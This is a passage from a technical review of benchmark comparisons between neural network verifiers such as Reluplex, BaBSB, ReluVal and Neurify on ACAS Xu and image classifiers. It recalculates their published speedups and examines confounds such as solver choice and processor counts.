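The gap between 16 and 2.5 fits the way the verifier works. For a SAT property, it can stop as soon as one of its random points violates the property, and it searches the parts with the lowest bounds first. For an UNSAT property, it has to split the entire region into parts whose bounds are all above zero, and random sampling doesn't help. Planet, by contrast, answers SAT only after it has fixed the phase of every unit, and it solved none of the SAT properties on ACAS in the group's later rerun.

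A single speedup for the whole suite would depend on the mix of the two kinds. If $p$ is the share of branch and bound's total time that it spends on SAT properties, the ratio of total times is

$$16p + 2.5(1 - p).$$

The average speedup is about 3.9 when 10% of the properties are false and 9.3 when 50% are. A suite with a larger share of false properties would make the new verifier look better without any change to either program. The relevant speedup is 2.5 for someone who wants to prove that a network is safe and 16 for someone searching for faults.

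Timeouts distort the comparison in both directions, and the net effect is unknown. Reluplex's 12 failures among the 162 properties add 86,400 seconds to its total and make the recorded speedup too low, while branch and bound's 5 failures add 36,000 seconds to its total and make the speedup too high.

Leaving out the 26 unsolved properties raises the speedup, because counting them at the time limit would have added 187,200 seconds to both totals and moved the overall ratio closer to 1. The exclusion is still reasonable, but it means the speedups describe only properties that at least one of these four programs could solve in 2017.

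### Differences between the programs besides their algorithms

The most serious confound is the linear-programming solver. Reluplex and Planet ran as released, with the free GLPK, while the group's own two programs used the commercial Gurobi. In the journal version, Bunel and colleagues call Gurobi potentially faster and ask readers to take this "key difference" into account. It matters especially for Planet, which, as Ehlers had noted, spends most of its time on linear programs.

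The study did not measure how much the choice of solver affected the results. If Gurobi were 2.5 times as fast as GLPK on these problems, and both verifiers spent nearly all their time in the solver, the entire UNSAT speedup would disappear and the SAT speedup would fall from 16 to about 6. The SAT result is therefore better evidence for the new algorithm than the UNSAT result. The difference of seven solved properties is also small enough that a faster solver could account for it.

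The difference in programming languages, by contrast, favored Reluplex and Planet. They are written in C++, which usually runs much faster than the Python of the group's own programs. Python probably slowed branch and bound only modestly on ACAS. Finding the smallest and largest values of 300 hidden units can take up to 600 linear programs for each part of the search, and Gurobi, which is compiled code, solves them. Python's overhead would have mattered more on CollisionDetection, where whole runs often lasted only seconds.

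The MILP results have a different problem. No open-source MILP verifier was available at the time, so the Oxford group wrote its own for the comparison. Researchers have less reason to optimise a competing method than its inventors do, and a weak implementation would have made branch and bound look better on ACAS.

*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), by Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar, compared the group's MILP program with a newer one by Vincent Tjeng and colleagues. Kumar had also worked on the 2017 study. They picked 100 properties at random from one of their image-classification experiments and set a time limit of one hour. The group's program averaged 1,732 seconds against 2,737 for the newer one, and did better on 78 of the 100 properties. Lu and Kumar note that the main difference between the two programs was how they computed the bounds for hidden units.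 The result makes it less likely that the MILP program in the 2017 study was a weak rival, whether deliberately or accidentally. However, the test used larger networks and came two years later, so it does not show how well the program was tuned in 2017.

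## The revised study and its hundredfold speedup (2018)

In May 2018, six months after the first version, Bunel and colleagues posted a rewritten study, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018). They kept the same computer, two-hour limit and 188 ACAS properties, but added a new verifier called BaBSB and replaced one of the three benchmark suites. They reported a speedup over Reluplex of about 100 times, whereas the 2017 averages had shown speedups of 16 times on SAT properties and 2.5 times on UNSAT ones.

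### Reluplex and Planet as branch and bound

Like the group's 2017 verifier, the rewrite treats every query as a search for the lowest value of a single output that is positive when the property holds. For a property made up of several inequalities, that output is the smallest of their margins if all of them must hold, and the largest if one is enough. A single search can therefore handle a property that Katz and colleagues had to break into separate queries.

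The general algorithm splits the problem and discards parts as the 2017 verifier did, and also records the lowest output found so far at any actual input. That output is an upper bound on the minimum, so the algorithm can drop every part whose lower bound is above it. To decide a property, a verifier can start this upper bound at zero.

The designer of a verifier still has to choose which part to take next, how to split it and how to compute the bounds. Bunel and colleagues describe Reluplex and Planet as two sets of these choices.

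| | Reluplex | Planet | BaBSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next part | No priority | No priority | Lowest bound first |
| Split | Phase of a ReLU that needed many repairs | Phase of a ReLU, with no network-specific rule | Half of one input range, chosen with fast bounds |
| Lower bound | Looser than Planet's triangles | Triangles built before the search | Triangles rebuilt for every part |
| Search for a counterexample | Repairing ReLUs one by one | None until every phase is fixed | Random points in each part |

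For one ReLU with input $c$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ and output $d$, both programs require $d \ge 0$ and $d \ge c$. Reluplex's relaxation adds only $d \le u$, while Planet's adds the sloping upper edge of its triangle. With $l = -1$, $u = 1$ and $c = 0$, Reluplex allows any $d$ up to 1 and Planet any $d$ up to one half. On the |x| network from the earlier examples, Planet's constraints can prove without a split that the output stays below 1.5, but Reluplex's cannot because they allow an output of 2.

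Reluplex fits the branch-and-bound scheme less naturally than Planet does. A reviewer of *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* pointed out that Reluplex keeps a value for every variable and changes these values to satisfy more constraints, as local search solvers do, and that optimisation researchers treat local search as a separate class from branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues count these changes as a search for an upper bound below zero, since a successful sequence of them ends in a counterexample. The reviewer also noted that branch and bound is a standard method and that only its application to verification was new. Still, the framework let the group change one design choice at a time and measure the effect.

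### How BaBSB chooses a split

The group's 2017 verifier, called BaB in the revised study, always splits the input region in half along its longest side. BaBSB adds "smart branching", which estimates what each possible split would achieve before making one.

The estimate comes from a bound that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter devised for robust optimisation. Every linear minimisation problem has a companion maximisation problem, called its dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives a value no higher than the true minimum. Finding the best dual solution would take as much work as solving the original problem, so Wong and Kolter instead construct a valid one in a single backward pass through the network.

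In effect, they replace each undecided ReLU with a straight line of slope $u/(u-l)$. The line passes through the origin if raising the unit's value raises the output, and follows the upper edge of Planet's triangle if raising it lowers the output. The network is then linear, so setting each input to one end of its range gives the minimum over a box.

For each input $i$, BaBSB computes this fast bound for the two halves that a cut would produce, $f_{i,0}$ and $f_{i,1}$. It then cuts the input

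$$i^* = \arg\max_i \, \min(f_{i,0},\, f_{i,1}),$$

which is the one whose worse half has the best bound. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so this takes ten fast bounds. Gurobi then computes tighter bounds for the two halves of the chosen cut. A misleading estimate can waste a split, but it cannot make the final answer wrong.

For example, suppose the smallest TwinStream network, which subtracts max(0, x) from itself for x between −1 and 2, has a margin of 0.5 and a second input z between 0 and 4 that adds 0.1z to the output. The true minimum is 0.5, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 2/3, or about −0.17. BaB splits z first because its range is longer, and the half with z below 2 still has a bound of −0.17. BaBSB compares the two splits and picks x, which gives bounds of 0.17 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the proof is complete after one split.

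The estimate takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. A network with 784 inputs would need 1,568 fast bounds before every split, which is one reason the group later developed a rule for splitting on ReLUs in convolutional networks.

### What the factor of a hundred compares

On ACAS, Reluplex solved 149 of the 188 properties (79.26%) within two hours, and BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour. Reluplex had solved 150 in the 2017 test, so its two results are close.

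Bunel and colleagues found that BaBSB matched Reluplex's final success rate in two orders of magnitude less time. If Reluplex needed the full 7,200 seconds, BaBSB needed about 72. This speedup is the horizontal distance between the two curves on a cactus plot at 149 solved properties, rather than the ratio of two average times.

A hypothetical set of five queries shows how far this measure can differ from an average.

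| Query | Reluplex (s) | BaBSB (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70 | 0.14 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |
| C | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| D | 7,000 | 50 | 140 |
| E | 7,200 (timeout) | 3,000 | 2.4 |

Reluplex reaches its final success rate of 80% after 7,000 seconds, when it solves query D. BaBSB has solved four of the five queries after 70 seconds, so the speedup at equal success rate is 100-fold. But the ratio of total times is only 4.5, the median ratio is 2.4, and Reluplex is faster on two queries. Reluplex solves the same four queries that BaBSB solves first, which need not happen in a real test.

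The measure depends on the slowest query that the baseline solves, and therefore on the time limit. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, Reluplex would solve only A, B and C in this example. It would reach its final success rate of 60% after 100 seconds, and BaBSB would reach 60% after 50 seconds, so the speedup would be 2.

The 2017 averages had the opposite weakness, since they depended on the 7,200 seconds recorded for each timeout. The 2018 measure does not need a value for timeouts, because it compares the programs at a success rate that both reached. It is a reasonable way to measure how much sooner a user could have the same number of results, but it is less useful for predicting the speedup on a particular property.

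The published figures only loosely constrain the ratio of total times. Reluplex's 39 failures alone account for 280,800 seconds. If BaBSB took 72 seconds on each of its first 149 properties, an hour on each of the next 36 and two hours on each of the last three, its total would be about 162,000 seconds. The ratio could be as low as 1.7. It was probably much higher, since few runs would have finished just before those limits, but calculating it would require the time for each property.

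The new figure reflects both a new program and a new measure. BaB solved 157 ACAS properties in 2017, compared with 185 for BaBSB, so part of the increase from 16 to 100 comes from a better program.

Reluplex again used GLPK while BaBSB used Gurobi. Even if a faster solver had made Reluplex 2.5 times faster, the speedup would still be 40, so the difference matters less than it did for the 2017 result on UNSAT properties. The problem format also complicates the comparison. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the single-output form requires max-pooling units, and rewriting these as ReLUs for Reluplex can add undecided ReLUs to the network. The group did not report how Reluplex performed on the same properties in their original form.

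### Fewer nodes at a higher cost per node

Bunel and colleagues traced the improvement by comparing versions of their verifier. BaBSB and BaB differ only in how they choose which input to split, and that difference accounted for a significant part of the gap on ACAS. The group attributed the rest to rebuilding the relaxation after every split, based on a comparison between Planet and reluBaB, the group's own phase-splitting version.

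The evidence for smart branching is the strongest, because BaBSB and BaB share their code, solver and bounds. The comparison between reluBaB and Planet is less controlled. Both split on ReLU phases and use triangle relaxations, but reluBaB also has a faster linear-programming solver, searches the part with the lowest bound first and tests random points for counterexamples. Planet uses conflict analysis to rule out combinations of phases that have already failed.

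A separate measurement supports the group's explanation. The group took regions centred on the point where a network's output is smallest, shrank them step by step, and computed the lower bound with a fixed relaxation and with a rebuilt one. Rebuilding gave higher bounds, and the gain was larger on a deep ACAS network than on the shallow collision network. This test compares only the bounds, so the difference between GLPK and Gurobi does not affect the result.

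The ablation compared smart branching only with cutting the longest side. Another NeurIPS reviewer criticised the small number of branching rules and suggested the solver SCIP, which has many built in. The results therefore show that smart branching beats a very simple rule, but not that it is the best available rule for ACAS.

BaBSB's advantage over Reluplex and Planet came from visiting far fewer nodes, or parts of the search. On the 20-property sample, it averaged 1.81 seconds per node, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet. At these rates, BaBSB is faster than Reluplex only if it visits less than a sixth as many nodes, and faster than Planet only if it visits less than about 1/1,200 as many.

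Such reductions are possible because each level of splitting can double the number of parts. Suppose one verifier has to split everything 12 levels deep before its bounds are good enough. Its search tree has 8,191 nodes, which would take about 41 minutes at Reluplex's rate. If tighter bounds let another verifier stop at level 6, its tree has only 127 nodes. At BaBSB's rate, each node would take six times as long, but the whole search would take less than 4 minutes, about a tenth of the first verifier's time.

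Smart branching cut the number of nodes to about a tenth of BaB's. It did not increase the average time per node, which was 2.11 seconds for BaB. If the sample's averages held for the whole suite, BaBSB would visit about 40 nodes in 72 seconds, while Reluplex would visit 24,000 in two hours. BaBSB would then have settled about four-fifths of the ACAS properties with 40 nodes or fewer each.

Node counts can also separate the effect of the algorithm from the speed of its linear-programming solver, because a faster solver does not by itself make the search tree smaller. They are still an imperfect measure, since Reluplex and BaBSB do different work at each node.

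### PCAMNIST replaces TwinStream

The new suite, PCAMNIST, has 27 problems based on MNIST digits. Bunel and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, and gave each network an image's values along the first few of those directions. They trained the networks to tell odd digits from even ones. Accuracy on test images was 87.3% for the network with five inputs and at least 95.2% for every other network.

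Each query tests whether the score for "odd" can exceed the score for "even" by more than a chosen amount. Changing that amount makes the property true or false by a known margin. The base problem has 10 inputs, 4 layers of 25 units and a margin of 1,000. The other problems each change one of these values.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 5, 10, 25, 100, 500, 784 |
| Layers | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
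| Units per layer | 10, 15, 25, 50, 100 |
| Margin (negative if the property is false) | ±1, ±10, ±50, ±100, ±1,000, ±10,000 |

These values give 26 distinct problems, one fewer than the published count. The problems use only 15 trained networks, because changing the margin does not require training a new one.

Solving times generally rose with the number of inputs and the width of the layers, and properties with margins close to zero were much harder than those that were clearly true or false. The trends were similar for all the methods, which suggested to Bunel and colleagues that some properties are hard for any solver. In the journal version, they caution against generalising from so few networks. Each architecture is also represented by only one network, so an unusual training run could look like an effect of depth or width. A margin of 1,000 may also be easier to prove in one network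 than another if their outputs have different scales.

PCAMNIST replaced TwinStream, the suite on which the group's branch-and-bound verifier had finished last in 2017, solving 23 of 81 properties. There were good reasons to prefer the new suite. Its networks have trained weights instead of random ones. Some of its properties are false, whereas TwinStream's are all true, so a program that always answered UNSAT would score 100% on TwinStream. PCAMNIST also covers a wider range, with up to 784 inputs instead of 25.

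The group said they created PCAMNIST because existing data sets did not let them study the effects of depth, width and the number of inputs. But TwinStream had already varied all three, along with the margin. It also covered every combination of its values, so it could show whether depth matters more in wide networks, for example, while PCAMNIST changes only one factor at a time and cannot. The reviewer who had questioned the description of Reluplex also found the motivation for PCAMNIST unclear and asked whether an existing data set would have been enough.

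Nothing in the published versions shows that the 2017 result was the reason for the change. But someone who read only the NeurIPS paper would see the hundredfold speedup on ACAS without learning that the same approach had come last on another suite. The journal version avoided this by keeping both suites. BaBSB and BaB were the worst methods on TwinStream there, so smart branching had not fixed the poor performance on that suite. The ACAS speedup is unaffected, but it is weaker evidence about other networks than the 2018 paper alone would suggest.

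### How the encoding changes the MILP baseline

Bunel and colleagues also tested how much their MILP baseline depended on the way they wrote the problem. For a ReLU with input $c$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $d$, their main encoding uses one variable $\delta$ that is 0 or 1:

$$d \ge 0, \qquad d \ge c, \qquad d \le u\,\delta, \qquad d \le c - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

Gurobi first lets $\delta$ take fractional values. The largest $d$ then occurs where its two upper limits are equal, at $\delta = (c - l)/(u - l)$. This maximum lies on the upper edge of Planet's triangle, so both methods start from the same relaxation if they use the same $l$ and $u$. An alternative encoding replaces $u$ and $-l$ with a single constant $M$, the larger of the two. With $l = -1$, $u = 9$ and $c = 0$, $d$ can reach 0.9 in the main encoding and 4.5 in the alternative. Katz and colleagues' "very large" constant loosens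 the limit even more.

The group compared four variants, all using Gurobi.

| Variant | Source of $l$ and $u$ | Constants | Gurobi's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet-opt | Planet's relaxation | $l$ and $u$ | Minimise the output, stop if it is negative |
| Planet-feasible | Planet's relaxation | $l$ and $u$ | Find any violation |
| Planet-symfeasible | Planet's relaxation | Single $M$ | Find any violation |
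| Interval | Bound propagation | $l$ and $u$ | Find any violation |

On ACAS, Interval was much slower than the other three, and Planet-symfeasible did somewhat worse than the two variants with separate constants. Bunel and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of times, so no exact ratio is available. On CollisionDetection, only Planet-opt solved every property. The other three failed on some properties because they returned invalid counterexamples, not because they ran out of time.

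The group used Planet-opt, the strongest variant, as the MILP baseline in its main comparison and called it MIPplanet. Choosing Interval instead would have made BaBSB's lead over MILP on ACAS look larger, even with the same solver and computer.

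## ReluVal and Neurify against Reluplex on ACAS Xu (2018)

BaBSB spent nearly two seconds on each part of its search because it solved many linear programs to get tight bounds. In 2018, Shiqi Wang, Kexin Pei and colleagues at Columbia University published two verifiers that start from bounds that take much less computation. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* introduced ReluVal and reported that it was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* introduced its successor, Neurify, and reported that it was 5,000 times faster than Reluplex and 20 times faster than ReluVal. Both papers list a time for every property, so anyone can recalculate the averages.

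### How ReluVal computes bounds

Plain bound propagation gives ranges that are too wide, as in the |x| example, because it ignores that units share inputs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a network computes 2x − x for x between 0 and 1, and plain bound propagation gives a range of −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

ReluVal bounds each unit's value above and below with linear expressions in the network's inputs, rather than with numbers. Repeated inputs can then cancel, so 2x − x simplifies to x and its range is exact. The method loses precision only at a ReLU where the bounds don't settle whether the input is positive or negative. There, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0 and, unless the upper expression is positive throughout the input region, replaces the upper expression with its largest value over that region.

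The search then works as follows:

1. Compute the output range for a box of inputs. If the range satisfies the property, discard the box.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the box's midpoint. If the output violates the property, answer SAT.
3. Otherwise, estimate how strongly each input affects the output, multiply that by the width of the input's range, and halve the range with the largest result.
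4. Repeat for both halves.

Step 3 estimates a range of possible gradients, since an undecided ReLU can have a slope of 0 or 1. If an input's gradient can't change sign, the output is highest at one end of that input's range and lowest at the other, so ReluVal checks the two ends instead of splitting the input.

Like the Oxford group's verifiers, ReluVal splits the input region, but it needs no linear-programming solver. It keeps two expressions per unit, each with six coefficients (one per input and a constant), so one pass through an ACAS Xu network's 13,000 weights takes about 156,000 multiplications. A processor core that does a billion multiplications per second would take less than 0.2 milliseconds. By this rough count, ReluVal could examine about ten thousand boxes in the time BaBSB needed for one.

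It may need many boxes, because its bounds are looser. Wang and colleagues proved that cutting every input range into $N$ equal pieces reduces the excess width of the output range to at most

$$\frac{2L\,w(X)}{N},$$

where $w(X)$ is the width of the original region and $L$ limits how fast the computed output range can grow with the input range. Halving this error limit means doubling $N$, which multiplies the number of boxes by 32 for five inputs. Keeping the formulas therefore matters a great deal. In the group's own test, they cut the average depth of the search by 49% compared with plain ranges, and the running time by 99.99%.

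### How Neurify tightens the bounds

Neurify keeps a formula even at an undecided ReLU. For a ReLU with input $c$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ and output $d$, it uses two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,c \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(c-l).$$

BaBSB uses these same lines to estimate quickly where to split. They differ from the true ReLU by at most $-ul/(u-l)$, whereas ReluVal's constant can be off by $u$, which is always larger.

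If these bounds don't prove the property, Neurify can pick the undecided ReLU with the greatest influence on the output and split the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. It gives both cases to a linear-programming solver. If neither has a solution, the property holds. If the solver finds a point, Neurify runs the network on it to check whether it is a real counterexample, and splits another ReLU if it isn't.

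A poster for *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes max(0, 2x − 3y), the other computes max(0, x + 4y), and the output is their sum. The property is that the output never exceeds 5.5, which is true because the largest output is 5, at x = y = 1.

The first unit is undecided, because 2x − 3y ranges from −3 to 2. ReluVal therefore replaces its upper expression with 2. The second unit is never negative and keeps its formula, so the output is at most 2 + x + 4y, which can reach 7. That is too high, and ReluVal halves the range of y. For y up to 0.5, the units are at most 2 and 3, which gives 5. For y from 0.5 up, they are at most 0.5 and 5, which gives 5.5, just enough for a proof. (ReluVal's gradient check would actually make this split unnecessary,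 because the output never falls as x or y rises.)

Neurify bounds the first unit by 0.4(2x − 3y + 3). Adding x + 4y gives 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2, which is at most 5.8. This is still above the limit of 5.5, but much closer to it than 7 is. Neurify then splits on the first unit. If that unit is zero, the output is x + 4y, which is at most 5. If it is positive, the output is 3x + y, and the condition 2x > 3y keeps that below about 3.7. With a limit of 5.9, Neurify would not have needed to split.

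The ACAS Xu results mainly test Neurify's new relaxation, not its ReLU splitting. Neurify splits the input region on these networks, as ReluVal does, according to *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), which reran Neurify. ReLU splitting matters more for images. On MNIST networks with 784 inputs and a ten-minute limit, Wang and colleagues found that adding the new relaxation to ReluVal settled 15% more cases on average, and that adding the relaxation and switching to ReLU splits settled up to 65% more.

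### ReluVal's fifteen properties

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on the ten ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues had used and on five new ones. In one version of the ReluVal paper, they say they ran Reluplex on their own hardware to make the comparison fair, so the baseline times are their own measurements. Each time in the table is the total for all the networks in that row, and ">" marks the rows in which they recorded a Reluplex timeout.

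| Property | Networks | Reluplex (s) | ReluVal (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | >443,560.73 | 14,603.27 | >30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420.40 | 117,243.26 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040.28 | 19,018.90 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,919.51 | 441.97 | 31 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,212.52 | 216.88 | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,330.82 | 46.59 | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | >86,400.00 | 9,240.29 | >9.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200.01 | 40.41 | 1,069 |
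| 9 | 1 | 116,441.97 | 15,639.52 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683.07 | 10.94 | 2,165 |
| 11 | 1 | 4,394.91 | 27.89 | 158 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556.28 | 0.104 | 24,580 |
| 13 | 1 | >172,800.00 | 148.21 | >1,166 |
| 14 | 2 | >172,810.86 | 288.98 | >598 |
| 15 | 2 | 31,328.26 | 876.80 | 36 |

According to the ReluVal paper's abstract, ReluVal verified within four hours a property that Reluplex had failed to settle in more than five days. Both times are totals for property 1 across 45 networks, so Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network and ReluVal 5.4 minutes. Katz and colleagues had already proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks in the original Reluplex experiments.

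Property 11, one of the new properties, follows from property 5, which Reluplex had already proved. Both cover the same network and input region. Property 5 requires "strong right" to have the best of the five scores, while property 11 only requires it to score better than "clear of conflict". Property 11 adds another speedup above 100 to the average.

### Recalculating the average of 200

None of the usual summary statistics gives a speedup of 200 times. The next table shows how much each statistic depends on properties 2 and 12, with each timeout counted at its recorded time.

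| Summary | All 15 rows | Without property 2 | Without property 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of total times | 8.5 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Median | 107 | 132 | 71 |
| Geometric mean | 120 | 168 | 82 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2,313 | 2,478 | 722 |
| Mean weighted by number of networks | 216 | 268 | 77 |

Reluplex took 1,513,100 seconds in total and ReluVal took 177,844. Property 2 accounts for 66% of ReluVal's time, and ReluVal was hardly faster than Reluplex on it. The property is false for most of the networks, so the task is usually to find a counterexample. Reluplex's repair loop moves towards one, while ReluVal tests midpoints, which may explain why ReluVal gained so little on this property.

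The arithmetic mean depends mostly on property 12, which ReluVal settled in about a tenth of a second. One extra second of start-up time on that property would cut its speedup from 24,580 to about 2,300 and the mean of all 15 speedups from 2,313 to 828.

The last row of the table comes closest to the published figure. It weights each property's speedup by the number of networks for that property, 176 in all. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they averaged, but they may have used this method, because it also reproduces their figure for Neurify over ReluVal. But 65% of the weighted sum comes from the single query for property 12.

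Leaving out the four timeouts (the rows marked ">") reduces the ratio of total times to 4.2, but the median stays at 107 and the geometric mean at 120.

### Processor cores and time limits

ReluVal divides its boxes among many threads, while Reluplex runs on one core. The boxes can be processed in parallel because they don't depend on one another, but Wang and colleagues found that a few threads with hard boxes kept running while most of the others sat idle, and added a method for redistributing the work.

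The ReluVal paper lists its server as having 16 cores in the body and 8 in the abstract. If ReluVal kept 16 cores busy throughout, it used about 2.85 million core-seconds, nearly twice as many as Reluplex. Its speedups on properties 2, 3, 7 and 9 are all below 16, so Reluplex would have used less core time on those four, although the figure for property 7 is only a lower bound. Measured in core time, the median speedup would drop from 107 to about 7. With 8 busy cores, the two programs would have used about the same total core time. Both calculations are worst cases for ReluVal, since some cores were probably idle part of the time.

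Even with 16 copies of Reluplex running in parallel, property 6 would take one core 61 hours unless the user split it into smaller searches. ReluVal finished all 15 properties in 49 hours.

Reluplex's time limits varied too. The recorded times suggest limits of one day for property 7 and two days for property 13, while property 6 took more than two and a half days and still finished. The entry for property 14 totals two days and 11 seconds for two networks, so either both runs stopped after a day, or one stopped after two days and the other finished almost immediately.

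Property 8 appears to be an unmarked timeout. Its Reluplex time is 43,200.01 seconds, a hundredth of a second over twelve hours. Katz and colleagues had found a counterexample in 40,102 seconds, and the Columbia group's other Reluplex runs took 12% to 24% longer than theirs. At that rate, property 8 would take 44,700 to 49,900 seconds, which is past a twelve-hour limit. The true speedup would then be roughly 1,110 to 1,240 instead of 1,069. This hardly affects the averages, but Reluplex would have failed to solve, within the limit, a property the table lists as solved.

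The choice of Reluplex times matters more for property 2. Katz and colleagues reported 82,882 seconds for 36 networks, and the Columbia group measured 123,420 seconds for 34. The gap is much larger than for the other properties, and neither paper explains it. Against the original time, ReluVal would be slower than Reluplex on this property. For property 6, using the original time would only lower the speedup from 4,729 to 3,870 times.

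### Neurify's table and its copied columns

Wang and colleagues compared Neurify with both older programs on the same fifteen properties. The ratios below are recalculated from their times.

| Property | Neurify (s) | Speedup over ReluVal | Speedup over Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 458.75 | 31.8 | >967 |
| 2 | 16,491.83 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 600.64 | 31.7 | 58 |
| 4 | 54.56 | 8.1 | 255 |
| 5 | 21.378 | 10.1 | 1,086 |
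| 6 | 1.48 | 31.5 | 148,872 |
| 7 | 563.55 | 16.4 | >153 |
| 8 | 33.17 | 1.2 | 1,302 |
| 9 | 921.06 | 17.0 | 126 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 9.4 | 20,416 |
| 11 | 0.62 | 45.0 | 7,089 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.8 | 19,664 |
| 13 | 38.11 | 3.9 | >4,534 |
| 14 | 22.87 | 12.6 | >7,556 |
| 15 | 91.71 | 9.6 | 342 |

The Reluplex and ReluVal times behind these ratios match those in the ReluVal paper to the hundredth of a second in all fifteen rows. Separate runs lasting hours or days would not agree that closely, so the times were copied.

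Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on a server with 8 cores, but reported 16 cores for ReluVal. This may have been one machine with its cores counted in two ways, since both servers had 256 GB of memory and the same version of Ubuntu, and the ReluVal abstract also lists 8 cores. If Neurify really had half as many cores, the comparison understates its speedup over ReluVal. Copying the earlier ReluVal times would exaggerate the speedup only if Neurify's server had faster cores. A difference in core speed is unlikely to explain a factor of ten, but it could easily explain the results for properties 8 and 12, where Neurify and ReluVal took nearly the same time.

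The set of networks may also have changed. The group left two networks out of property 2 in the ReluVal paper because rounding errors made Reluplex report false counterexamples for them. The ReluVal table covers 176 queries, but Neurify's summary lists 178 (141 proved and 37 violated). If Neurify's time for property 2 includes those two networks, it covers 36 networks and is being compared with times for 34, which puts Neurify at a disadvantage.

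The averages vary as widely as ReluVal's did:

| Summary | Neurify over ReluVal | Neurify over Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of total times | 9.2 | 78 |
| Median | 10.1 | 1,086 |
| Geometric mean | 10.0 | 1,196 |
| Arithmetic mean | 15.7 | 14,162 |
| Mean weighted by number of networks | 20.0 | 1,568 |

The published average speedup of 20 times over ReluVal matches the weighted mean. For a typical property, 10 times is a better estimate because it is close to the median, the geometric mean and the ratio of total times.

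The claimed 5,000-fold speedup over Reluplex is harder to explain. It appears as an average in the introduction, as a maximum ("up to") in the experiments section, and as just "5000 times faster" on the poster. It can't be a maximum, because five of the fifteen speedups are higher and the largest is 148,872. No standard average gives 5,000 either. The closest is the arithmetic mean without property 6, about 4,540.

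Neurify would still be well ahead of Reluplex after a correction for parallelism. If it kept all 8 cores busy, it used about 154,000 core-seconds in total, roughly a tenth of Reluplex's time. Reluplex would be ahead only on property 2, and only slightly. The number of cores Neurify uses depends on the machine. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), another group found that Neurify used up to 22 processors on their computer, so they also tested a single-threaded version against their own single-threaded tool.

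### What a later rerun found

Two years later, *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) compared ReluVal and Reluplex on one desktop computer. The test covered properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, with a limit of five hours per query. ReluVal could use eight processors, while Reluplex ran without parallelism. The last column divides the speedup by eight, which assumes ReluVal kept all eight processors busy.

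| Property | Reluplex (s) | ReluVal (s) | Speedup | Speedup by core time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | >462,208 | 467 | >990 | >124 |
| 2 | >153,292 | 28,019 | >5.5 | >0.7 |
| 3 | 28,454 | 759 | 37 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 11,880 | 56 | 212 | 27 |

ReluVal settled all 180 queries, while Reluplex timed out on 17 for property 1 and 2 for property 2. The speedups are all several times higher than those the Columbia group had published for the same properties. Reluplex's times had changed little, but ReluVal's fell from 14,603 seconds to 467 for property 1 and from 19,019 seconds to 759 for property 3. Running ReluVal on a desktop computer is unlikely to have made it 25 to 31 times faster. The new times for properties 1, 3 and 4 are close to those published for Neurify, so the public ReluVal code may have gained tighter bounds after the paper came out. Different settings could also have contributed.

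Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, reported even shorter ReluVal times of 416 seconds for property 3 and 27 seconds for property 4, using four cores. The two papers give the same Reluplex times, to the nearest second, for these properties, so they provide only one independent measurement of the baseline. Their ReluVal times differ by a factor of about two, with the shorter times coming from the run with fewer cores, which gives some idea of how much such results depend on the set-up.

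In the desktop test, parallelism can account for at most an eightfold speedup on properties 1, 3 and 4, which leaves a further speedup of about 5 to more than 120 times. Most of the gain on properties 1 and 4 must therefore come from the algorithm, which replaces thousands of slow solver steps with a quick calculation for each box. On property 3, parallelism and the algorithm could contribute about equally. On property 2, ReluVal finished much sooner than Reluplex, but possibly only because it had more processors.

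## Fast-Lin and MIPVerify against Reluplex on small image classifiers (2018)

In 2018, two papers reported large speedups over Reluplex on small digit classifiers, using verifiers that don't split the input region. Splitting suits ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but a digit image has 784. The Fast-Lin paper reported a speedup of more than 10,000 times, and the MIPVerify paper reported one of two to three orders of magnitude. But Fast-Lin and Reluplex compute different quantities, and the MIPVerify paper reused the Reluplex times from the Fast-Lin paper.

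### The smallest change that alters a label

Both groups measured how far an image can change before the network gives it a different label. For an image $x_0$ with label $c$ and some other label $j$, the minimum distortion is

$$r_0 = \min_x \|x - x_0\|_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad f_j(x) \ge f_c(x),$$

where $f_c$ and $f_j$ are the scores of the two labels. If $r_0$ is 0.08, on a scale where black to white is 1, then changing every pixel by less than 0.08 can't make the network prefer label $j$.

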